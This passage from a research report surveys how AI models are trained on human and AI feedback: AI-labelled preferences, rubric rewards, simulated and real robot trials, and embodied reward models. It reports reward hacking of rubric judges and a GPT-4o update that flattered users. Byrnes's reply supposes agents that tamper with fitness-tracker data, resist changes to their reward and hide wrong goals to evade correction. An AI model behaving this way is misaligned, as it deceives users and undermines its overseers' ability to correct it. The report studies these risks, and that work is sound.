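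The table shows how often the final policy beat the starting policy, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mixed datasets used 6% of the human labels for dialogue and 7% for summaries.

| Source of labels | Anthropic's dialogue data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
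| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Without human labels, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy on dialogue only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when people labelled the selected pairs. Xu and colleagues think their mixture beat the all-human dataset because it left out noisy labels.

The saving may be smaller with ordinary annotators. Xu and colleagues' best reward models predicted about 90% of the human choices in the dialogue data, while the models that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels from the same collection predicted 72–76%. This suggests that the human labels in Xu and colleagues' experiment were probably unusually consistent.

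Model labels also worked well for classification. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), hate-speech detectors trained on 25,000 model labels beat those trained on human labels for three of four underlying language models. The model labels cost less than $100, and the human labels cost $100–400. However, classifying a comment is simpler than rewarding open-ended answers.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

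A rubric breaks the judgement of an answer into separate criteria, each with a weight. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. The policy then wrote 16 answers, and a second model judged them against the criteria. In the simplest version,

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

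One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), an optional one (0.3) and one about avoiding a pitfall (0.9), for a total weight of 5.3.

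Suppose an answer uses the formula and the patient's data correctly but recommends the full 780. A strict judge would credit one essential and one important criterion, for a reward of 32%. Another criterion asks for the calculation followed by the safer dose. A careless judge who credited that criterion for the calculation alone would raise the reward to 45%.

Gunjal and colleagues tested their policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

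| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model could therefore write the rubric instead of physicians, but it did better when given a good answer to work from. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in training and also judged the test answers, so the policies may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Training with rubrics also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, where scores depend much less on the judge.

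### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how far policies exploit their judge by training some against GPT-4o-mini and others against a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the same criteria. Early in medical training with GPT-4o-mini, all three rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

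The judge's most common error, about a third of the total, was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer had met only some of them, as in the bicarbonate example.

A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three frontier models to compare a policy's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

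About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% went to accuracy or to avoiding unwanted content. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be wrong or tedious. HealthBench's own rubrics also favour inclusion, which carries 76% of their weight, so a higher HealthBench score does not guarantee better answers overall.

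These findings also rest on AI judges, and the researchers trained only one policy in each setting. Rubrics don't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on instruction-following prompts shortened the average answer by a third and raised the share with a perfect score from 26% to 37%. The AI judge cost about $12, the price of 18 human labels by Lee and colleagues' estimate. The $12 excludes the work of the experts who had prepared roughly 3,000 criteria.

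### Automatic checks outside mathematics and code

A verifiable reward is usually 1 if an answer passes a check, such as matching a stored answer, and 0 if it fails. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this works only where there is a correct result to check against.

Gunjal and colleagues describe several attempts to extend verifiable rewards to new subjects. One project trained a model on 200,000 questions from fields including physics, finance and policy, and the model improved by ten points on a broad test of knowledge. Another covered medicine, chemistry, psychology and economics, but it used a trained reward model to check answers, which is closer to AI feedback than to a mechanical test. A third used multiple-choice medical questions. None of these projects extends the method to work without a known answer, such as comforting someone.

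Checking only the final answer can reward faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning in mathematics. It also reports that using automatic checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### People who judge with a model's critique

Another option is to keep the annotator and make the work easier. A model lists possible faults in an answer, with the evidence for them, and the annotator checks the list before choosing a label. The rest of RLHF stays the same. This costs more than using a fully automatic judge.

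How much a critic helps depends partly on how people interpret a critique that finds no fault. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, annotators approved 41% of wrong answers before RLHF. Suppose a critic exposes 60 out of 100 wrong answers and annotators reject all of those. If they judge the other 40 as they would have without help, they approve about 16. If they assume that an answer is right whenever the critic finds no fault, they approve all 40, almost as many as the 41 they would have approved without the critic.

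Bai and colleagues found that a model's revisions were less harmful when it wrote a critique first, so critiques can contain useful information. But in that experiment a model acted on the critiques, and a person might overlook a good critique or believe a bad one.

### How AI judges' biases differ

AI judges can be sensitive to the order of the answers, although order barely affected the annotators in the dataset from Wang, Zeng and colleagues. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the smallest version of PaLM 2 still chose the same position in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest version. This bias is easy to reduce by asking the judge again with the order reversed and averaging the two results.

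Both kinds of label favoured longer text. Summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, win rates against the starting policy fell to 61% for human labels and 59% for AI labels.

An AI judge also applies the same biases to every answer, whereas the biases of different annotators can partly cancel out. Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the rubric experiments, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the stronger judge, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Still, the three frontier models agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

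### Where the human judgement goes

Replacing human labels moves human judgement to an earlier stage, when developers choose the principles. Bai and colleagues write that developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles", even if those principles remain hidden. The team chose its own principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should revise them.

One advantage of using ten written principles is that people can read them, whereas nobody can summarise what tens of thousands of labels reward. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) emphasises this contrast between explicit and implicit values, but calls Anthropic's approach "private". In Coyne's terms, a company that writes its own principles extends its designers' judgement. If the annotators were supposed to speak for the public, replacing them removes that representation unless the public helps write the principles.

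Mistakes at this earlier stage also spread further, because a poorly worded principle or a missing test can affect every answer it applies to, whereas an annotator's error affects only one label.

### Rewards from the environment

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), object to what they call human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. For example, an expert might rate a health assistant's advice without knowing whether it improved anyone's health. They argue that an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that experts fail to appreciate, which limits its performance. They would instead use grounded rewards, which are based on measurements of the world such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material.

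Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

People still have two roles in this proposal. They can report consequences they have experienced, such as whether a cake tasted good, which Silver and Sutton count as grounded feedback. They also set the goal. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to increase that reward, and the network adjusts how it combines the measurements based on the user's satisfaction. The agent could then do a large amount of learning independently, guided by a small amount of human feedback.

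Training on human judgements can produce better work than people produce themselves, as long as they can recognise that it is better. In Lee and colleagues' study, people preferred the RLHF policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 80% of the time. Human feedback does limit what a model can learn where annotators undervalue good work.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align reinforcement learning agents, agrees that learning from experience could produce far more capable systems, but argues that the proposal does not explain how to give such a system goals that match what people want. For example, an agent rewarded based on its user's fitness measurements might force the user to exercise.

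Byrnes also doubts that user feedback can fix this by adjusting the reward, because every available combination of measurements may be unsafe. For example, if heart rate, sleep and steps all come from one wearable device and the agent can alter that device's data, it can get a perfect score without making the user fitter, whatever weight each measurement has.

Another problem is that an agent's goals can differ from its reward. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. An agent might similarly resist a change to its reward that would alter its current goals.

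Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards through trial and error. They accept that this cannot guarantee perfect alignment and that autonomous agents leave fewer chances to intervene. Byrnes replies that correction works only until an agent can plan around it, after which an agent with the wrong goals would have a reason to hide them. Restricting agents to short-term goals might help but would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes thinks that a safe reward probably exists but that nobody has found one.

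The GPT-4o update of April 2025 offers some support to both sides. Thumbs-up data probably contributed to the model's flattery, and Silver and Sutton include such "likes" among their grounded signals. Feedback from real use can therefore be as easy to exploit as an expert's rating. But OpenAI restored an earlier version within days, as Silver and Sutton would hope. The chatbot had no way to prevent this, so the episode does not test Byrnes's prediction about agents that could resist correction.

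## Trials that train simulated and real robots on human feedback

RLHF worked on simulated robots before it worked on language tasks. It is less clear how much that early success depended on simulation, and whether later trials on real robots relied on human judgement.

### Simulated bodies and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the programmed reward. An annotator watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie or said they could not tell. The reward model scored every moment, and the Bradley–Terry formula used each clip's total to predict the annotator's choice. A single choice could therefore teach the model about many movements. The researchers assumed that annotators answered at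 random 10% of the time, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as ones trained on the programmed reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, agents improved substantially at most games, but they never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained with a similar algorithm on the game's own score, because annotators gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each result from human feedback comes from a single training run, so some differences between tasks may be chance.

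Most of these labels added little to what a programmer could have written down. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, annotators were instructed to prefer the robot whose centre moved to the right and to break ties by height. In Coyne's terms, the annotators were extending the judgement of designers who already knew exactly what they wanted.

The backflip is a better test, because the benchmark had no reward for it. The researchers gave about 900 comparisons in under an hour, and Hopper learned to flip repeatedly and land upright. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, and the resulting flip was "a lot less elegant".

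The clips in those 900 comparisons contained about 45 minutes of motion, while the policy practised for about 70 simulated hours. The reward model scored the rest of the practice without human help. The simulator ran much faster than real time, but a single real robot would have needed almost nine eight-hour days for the same practice, and someone would have had to pick it up whenever it fell.

Christiano and colleagues also had to keep collecting labels as the policy changed. In a test with labels produced by a program, when they collected all the labels at the start of training, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

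The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp its object comes from the same project. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped annotators judge depth. The standard rewards for these robot tasks also penalised high torque, the turning force in a robot's joints, but annotators could not see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty.

Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, acknowledged at the time that the results were limited to very simple environments (The Register, *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017).

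### Fewer labels, mostly from programs

Later work on simulated robots needed far fewer labels. In *PEBBLE* (2021), the robot first explores by seeking unfamiliar positions, so the earliest clips show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. The method also rescores all the robot's past experience whenever the reward model changes, so that experience remains useful. People used it to teach Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200.

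Human labels also corrected a flaw in a programmed reward. A simulated walker had earned the maximum score by walking on one leg, and 200 human comparisons taught it to use both. But the researchers gave all these labels themselves, and they knew the method and wanted it to work.

For the main benchmarks, a program supplied the labels by checking which clip earned more of the true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes and were unaffected by fatigue. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that earlier methods needed up to 50,000 such labels for some manipulation tasks. These tasks are harder to teach partly because they have stages. An annotator can't judge where a robot puts a block until the robot has learned to pick one up.

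A reward model can need fewer labels if it also learns from unlabelled practice. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained the reward model to predict the result of each action, so that it could recognise different actions with similar results. On a simulated walking task with 50 labels, PEBBLE reached 21% of the performance of training on the true reward. Adding the predictions raised this to 66%, compared with 74% for PEBBLE alone with 500 labels.

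The gains were less reliable in manipulation. On a task of sweeping an object into a target, one version of the method reached 47% with 10,000 labels, compared with 28% for PEBBLE, but another version failed completely. All the labels in this study came from programs, some of which were designed to make errors.

Hejna and Sadigh instead trained a reward model on ten earlier tasks and adapted it to six new ones. With a twentieth of the labels PEBBLE had used, the simulated robots succeeded nearly every time on almost all of the new tasks.

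Hejna and Sadigh then had people compare the clips instead of a program, but people often could not tell them apart. The system chose pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, and the clips in these pairs tended to differ only in small details, such as slight changes in the robot's joints. A program can compare such clips exactly, so the problem had not appeared in tests with programmed labels. After Hejna and Sadigh let people skip difficult pairs and chose more pairs at random, people could train policies in simulation.

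The same study also tested policies on a real robot arm, after training them in simulation on comparisons labelled by a program rather than by people. The arm reached to within about 6 centimetres of its goal on average, and pushed a block to within 6 centimetres of one goal and 19 of another. PEBBLE's policies missed by 11 to 28 centimetres. The test shows that a policy trained on comparisons can work on hardware, but it gives little evidence of how well people could compare a real robot's attempts.

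People can also describe what they want in words and have a language model turn the description into reward code. One sentence about stacking plates by size may replace many comparisons, because annotators would otherwise have to compare enough examples to show that size matters, rather than colour, position or anything else that varies. But the code can only use quantities the system measures. A simulator stores every plate's position, while a real robot has to estimate it from camera images.

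### How people differ from a program

The program's labels would be a reasonable substitute for people's if both led to similar policies. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this with 2,033 people from 46 countries in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using ten rounds of 100 labels for each task. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority's choice became the label.

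The table shows performance as a percentage of what training on the programmed reward achieved at the same stage. The early figures come from a short period of training after the first round of labels, and the late figures are averages over the period after the last round.

| Task | Early, people | Early, program | Late, people | Late, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 66% | 54% | 61% | 96% |
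| Walking | 87% | 69% | 80% | 91% |
| Running | 101% | 96% | 53% | 60% |

People did better than the program at first, when the robot was mostly flailing. They often declared a tie between two bad clips, whereas the program always picked a winner, however small the difference. Metcalf and colleagues think these ties made the early human labels more useful. As the clips came closer to the target behaviour, people's labels became less helpful. The policy they trained for walking learned to run instead, with both feet leaving the ground.

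The late comparison is biased towards the program, because the reward used to measure performance also generated the program's labels. A robot that stood in a way people liked but the benchmark did not reward would have scored badly. Even so, the result suggests that studies using only programmed labels may overstate how well people can teach the final details of a movement.

The experiment also supports the earlier point that agreement is a poor measure of label quality. Chance-corrected agreement among annotators rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, while policies trained on their labels fell behind those trained on the program's. Metcalf and colleagues also trained policies on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement. For walking, these policies reached 56%, compared with 87% for policies trained on randomly chosen pairs and 49% for those trained on the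 pairs with the least agreement.

Using the majority choice of 50 people removed most of the random error that a single annotator would introduce. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists other problems that don't arise when a program supplies the labels, including fatigue, distraction and misunderstood instructions. Delays in labelling, which a faster simulator can't shorten, also affect training. In the 2017 experiments, Hopper's progress became irregular because one contractor did not label on the usual schedule.

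### Taking over from a real robot

From a comparison, a robot can learn which of two attempts was better, but not what to do instead. Demonstrations provide that information, and researchers soon combined the two. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used this combination to beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Some of the most successful trials on real robots rely even more on people showing the robot what to do.

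*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains a real robot in three steps. First, an operator controls the robot remotely to produce examples of success and failure, typically 200 positive and 1,000 negative data points, which takes about five minutes. A classifier learns to tell success from failure in camera images, and its output becomes the reward. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task. Finally, the robot practises by itself while the operator watches and takes control with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from.

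The tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and fitting a flexible belt around pulleys. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the belt took 6. The finished policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task and averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt.

Luo and colleagues also trained policies to imitate people, without a reward. For most tasks, these policies had the same number of practice attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. On average, they succeeded only 49.7% of the time and took 9.6 seconds. The reward therefore added information that the operator's movements did not contain. A policy that imitates people copies their slow or clumsy corrections along with the good ones, while a policy trained on a reward can discover a faster method.

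The takeovers mattered as well. Luo and colleagues removed them in three tasks and increased the number of demonstrations to 200.

| Task | Demonstrations and takeovers | 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Takeovers turned complete failure into complete success on the dashboard task but were unnecessary for flipping. They were impractical when the robot used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower, because the movement was too fast for anyone to correct. The robot instead learned that task from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts.

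HIL-SERL only partly tests RLHF as this report has described it. People set the standard of success, and a model learned it from their examples. But nobody compared two attempts, and whether a memory card is fully in its slot is a matter of fact. The trial is strong evidence that a modest amount of human help can teach a real robot a precise skill, but weaker evidence about preferences that are hard to define, such as how carefully a robot should move around a person.

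### Success marks for laundry and coffee

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applied human feedback to longer tasks. Its method, RECAP, starts from a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The team had already trained this policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They gave it further demonstrations of each new task, then had it practise on a real robot. People marked every attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes took over to correct the robot.

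One mark for an attempt that lasts several minutes does not identify which movements helped. RECAP therefore turns the mark into a reward for every step:

- −1 for each step before the end;
- 0 at the end of a successful attempt;
- a large penalty at the end of a failed one.

A second model, called a value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come. For a successful attempt this is minus the number of steps remaining, so a prediction of −60 means that success is about 60 steps away. RECAP then calculates the advantage of an action, which measures how much better things went than predicted:

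advantage = reward over the next few steps + later prediction − earlier prediction.

If the prediction rises from −60 to −40 over ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 40 + 60 = 10, because the robot made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten. RECAP labels actions with a sufficiently high advantage as positive and the others as negative, and trains the policy on both. When the robot works, RECAP instructs it to produce positive actions. The expert's corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that experts correct well.

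RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, which were folding varied laundry and making espresso. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. A third assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

Much of the gain in successes per hour probably came from speed. If failures fell from 20% to 10%, for example, the success rate would rise by only an eighth, and faster work would have to account for the rest of the doubling. The penalty on each step encourages the robot to work faster and needs no human judgement. People's marks were still necessary, because without them the robot could have scored well by finishing quickly and badly.

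Amin and colleagues use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot actions it would not have tried. They are cautious about relying on takeovers for more because interruptions disrupt the robot's work, even experts correct inconsistently, and occasional corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed.

A success mark, like a comparison, carries at most one bit of information, but it needs only one attempt instead of two. However, it does not show which of two successful attempts was better. Comparisons could provide that information, and Amin and colleagues cite a robotics group led by Zhang that used direct preference optimisation to improve a robot's pick-and-place skills from human preferences.

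### Which obstacles the trials overcame

Working on real hardware involves several separate obstacles, and a trial that overcomes one may simply have avoided another.

| Obstacle | Preference learning in simulation | HIL-SERL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot time | Avoided it, because simulators outrun real time | Overcame it for short tasks | Reduced it by starting from a pretrained policy |
| Resets | Avoided them | Used scripted motions or a person | Needed fresh laundry, cardboard or coffee |
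| Dangerous failures | Avoided them | Limited them with a cautious controller and takeovers | Limited them with takeovers |
| Unseen forces | Dropped the penalty on torque | Overcame them where they changed the visible result | Judged only the result |
| Breadth of tasks | Reused rewards across similar tasks | Trained a separate policy for each task | Pretrained broadly, then specialised |

HIL-SERL provides the clearest evidence on robot time. Its 12 separately trained policies took about 24 hours in total, or two hours each. Two hours with an operator nearby is practical for a factory that needs one skill thousands of times. At the same rate, a household robot that needed 1,000 skills would take 2,000 hours to train, or 250 eight-hour days, unless learning one task helped with the next.

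Luo and colleagues designed some tasks to make resets easier. They counted a memory card as inserted before its lock engaged, so the robot could pull it out and try again. In several tasks, the robot started out already holding the part. These choices are sensible for an experiment, but they leave out work a robot would have to do in ordinary use.

Danger is harder to assess from the success rates. A policy that succeeds in 100 out of 100 trials could still fail up to about 3% of the time, at 95% confidence. That failure rate may be acceptable for a robot handling a memory card, but not for one carrying hot liquid past a child. The failures in these trials mostly risked damage to objects, and an operator was there to intervene during HIL-SERL's training.

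Simulation can hide such dangers. One of Hejna and Sadigh's tasks was to close a door, and they note that a robot can do this by slamming its arm into the door, which does no damage in a simulator. An annotator who saw the clip might object, but would reward it if they cared only about whether the door closed.

A robot can learn to control some forces that nobody sees, as long as they affect the result. Pressing too hard on a memory card tilts it in the gripper and makes the attempt fail, so the robot can still learn the right pressure from a reward based on camera images. HIL-SERL's policies could also receive force readings, which helped them respond to contact even though the reward did not measure force. The computer started after the robot had assembled its whole motherboard, which suggests that training had not damaged the parts.

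This does not help when the harm appears later. RECAP's robots had cameras and sensors for the positions of their joints and grippers, but the policy received no direct measurement of force. If a robot stretched a shirt while folding it neatly, the attempt would still count as a success, as with the bruised fruit in the earlier example.

How broadly these results apply is the least settled question. RECAP's laundry policy trained on 11 types of item, from socks to button-up shirts, but the researchers measured its performance on the varied-laundry task with the button-up shirt, one of the hardest. Before it specialised, the policy had trained on demonstrations from many tasks and robots, which probably reduced the practice it needed. Those demonstrations took far more human time than the marks and corrections that followed.

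Newer systems extend both approaches. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several that use human takeovers to improve vision-language-action models, and one in which the robot asks for help when its policy is uncertain. It criticises this line of work for requiring a whole task to be learned at once through reinforcement learning, and for not explicitly addressing changes in how the scene looks. A robot that has learned to insert a part may have to relearn the task when the lighting changes.

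*ReF-HIL* (2026) tries to make better use of each human correction. It compares its method with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm, including precise assembly and handling soft objects, and measures how often the robot succeeded and how often people had to step in. Each task still began with 20 successful human demonstrations.

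## Tests of automatic judges of physical behaviour against human annotators

In the robot trials, RECAP needed a person to mark every attempt, and HIL-SERL needed a new success classifier for each task. An embodied reward model could replace both. It scores each moment of a robot video against a written description of the task. One model could supply the reward for many tasks and robots, provided its scores match the judgements people would have made of attempts they never saw.

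### How embodied reward models learn to score

The labels that take the least human effort are based on a frame's position in a video. Developers take a successful demonstration and label each frame with the fraction of the video that has passed, so frame 30 of 60 gets 0.5. The only human judgement needed is whether the demonstration succeeded. But these progress labels are accurate only if progress is steady, and they don't suit failed attempts, in which progress may rise, fall or never begin.

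A model trained only on successes may also learn to treat movement as progress. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot that sweeps a rag across a table and stops before the stain is gone. A score that tracks the motion would still rise, even though the robot failed the task.

Developers can make artificial failures by altering successful videos. They play part of a video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and lower the progress labels to match. They also pair videos with the instruction for a different task and set the progress to zero. This takes almost no effort, but a reversed video only shows a cup returning neatly to where it started, never slipping out of the gripper.

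Another method, GVL, needs no training on robot videos. It prompts a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to score each frame from 0 to 100. The frames are shown in random order so that the model can't give them higher scores just because they come later.

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) combined progress labels with comparisons of whole attempts. They collected over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failures. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, their model learns to rank the successful one higher, even if nobody has labelled how far the failed attempt got. The training resembles RLHF, but annotators did not compare the videos. The preferences come from information already in the datasets, such as which attempts failed and, in some cases, people's scores for partial success.

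The researchers tested three versions of the model on new recordings from three institutions. The table shows how consistently scores rose over time in successful videos, and how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Training data | Scores rise with time | Attempts ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels | 0.93 | 0.31 |
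| Progress labels and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there were no ties, the ranking figures would mean that the three versions ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. The first measure, which is common in this field, hardly changed while the rankings improved greatly. It uses only successful videos, so it can't detect a model that also gives high scores to failures.

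Liang and colleagues then used their reward model to train a policy on a real robot arm. After about 45 minutes of practice, its success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85%. The reward model scored the robot's behaviour and determined when it had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. Training with an earlier reward model, RoboReward, reached 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. On a harder task, putting corn in a pot and covering it with a lid, the success rate was 70% with Liang and colleagues' model and 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so chance could explain part of the gap on the bowl task, but it is unlikely to explain the larger gap on the corn task.

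The policy's success does not prove that the reward model judges behaviour well in general. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully. It is also easy to see whether a bowl is on a table, but harder to see whether the robot handled it carefully.

### Three reward models against people's scores

*RoboArena*, the system for comparing finished policies on real robots, provides a broader test. Its annotators choose their own tasks and don't know which two policies they are running. They score each attempt from 0 (no progress) to 100 (success), choose the better policy and write a short explanation. Each annotator decides what makes a policy better, so one may prefer the faster policy and another the gentler one.

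In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy used people's scores for 723 of these tasks to test three reward models. GVL used GPT-5. ReWind was trained on successful demonstrations and altered copies of them. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels, and it also receives an image of the finished task. For every pair of attempts that people had scored differently, the researchers added up each model's scores over time and checked whether the totals ranked the attempts in the same order as people had.

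The reward models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to 52–62% for using tools, such as erasing a whiteboard.

The figures for the harder tasks, tool use and pouring, are less precise because they come from 47 and 30 tasks, compared with 427 for picking and placing. People may disagree more about how well a robot used a tool, which would lower the agreement that even a good judge could reach with them. Adding up scores over time might also distort some rankings, because a robot that stalls halfway for a long time can collect a higher total than one that finishes quickly, unless the videos have the same number of frames.

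Individual videos show the problem more clearly. Tian and colleagues instructed their own robot to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models gave high scores because the robot was still moving the lid towards the table. In another video, GVL's and ReWind's scores kept rising while a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some outside the plate.

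One explanation is that the models lack information about force, touch and sound. Tian and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because people judge these behaviours accurately without measuring forces. But RoboArena's annotators run the robots themselves, so they can hear a collision and may see something the cameras missed. The reply is more convincing for the lid and the nuts, where the failures are visible in the video.

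### The shortage of recorded failures

Tian and colleagues attribute the high scores to a lack of failures in the training data. Bad text is plentiful and easy to generate, but a failed robot attempt takes time and may damage something. Most robot datasets were also built for imitation, so their creators removed the failures. Companies that test self-driving cars have recorded dangerous situations but publish few of the recordings.

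The researchers tested whether examples of bad behaviour for each task would help GVL. Written descriptions, condensed from the annotators' explanations, made little or no difference. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where the mistakes were easy to see.

Judging of tool use and pouring improved only when the examples also included a score for every moment. People had scored only whole attempts, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the two attempts in the same order as the annotator. The scores for the worse attempt became an example of how to judge bad behaviour. This improved accuracy by about 10% on the hardest tasks.

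A few human judgements can therefore improve an automatic judge, but this experiment used failures from the same tasks as the test, so it does not show that GVL would improve on a task with no recorded failures. Liang and colleagues provide stronger evidence of general improvement, because adding failed attempts to training helped on new recordings, including some from types of robot that the model had never seen.

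Tian and colleagues call on laboratories and companies to publish the failures that occur in routine work, so that researchers don't have to cause more. They also suggest simulating failures, although simulators are least reliable for complicated contact and rare events. They reject measuring a reward model's uncertainty instead of collecting failures, because if a model has seen only successes, developers cannot check how often it mistakes a failure for a success.

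### Close calls and false alarms

An average agreement rate can hide weak performance on the comparisons that matter most. In *RoboGrade* (2026), two annotators compared 200 pairs of robot attempts and agreed with each other 88% of the time. An automatic score of execution quality matched their judgements 80% of the time. On RoboArena's data, the same score matched people's judgements on 91% of pairs in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed. When both attempts had failed, it matched only 45% of the preferences people expressed, but 85% of their ties.

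When a robot first learns a hard task, most pairs of attempts contain two failures, and the robot learns little from a reward that doesn't reflect which one came closer to success. Once the robot is reliable, most pairs contain two successes that differ only in quality. *RoboGrade* reports that, for successful attempts with equal progress, adding penalties for poor execution raised the score's agreement with people's preferences from 20% to 70%. But with the penalties, the score matched people's judgements in only 35% of the cases where they saw no difference, compared with 83% for a score based on progress alone.

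Finding the moment when something goes wrong is harder still. In *FLORA* (2026), people labelled the quality of a two-armed robot's actions at 4,861 points in 40 recordings. The paper's new judge detected 53.3% of the failures, while the other judges tested detected at most 11.7%. It also wrongly flagged about 11% of normal moments. If 5% of moments were failures, about four in five of its warnings would be false alarms, and training on those warnings could discourage a lot of good behaviour.

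The annotators may also be wrong. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, notes that an agreement rate does not show whether the judge or the reference label was wrong when the two disagree. The rate also applies only to behaviour similar to the attempts used to measure it, so a judge may need new human labels as the policy changes, as Meta's reward models did.

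### From grid games to a robot arm

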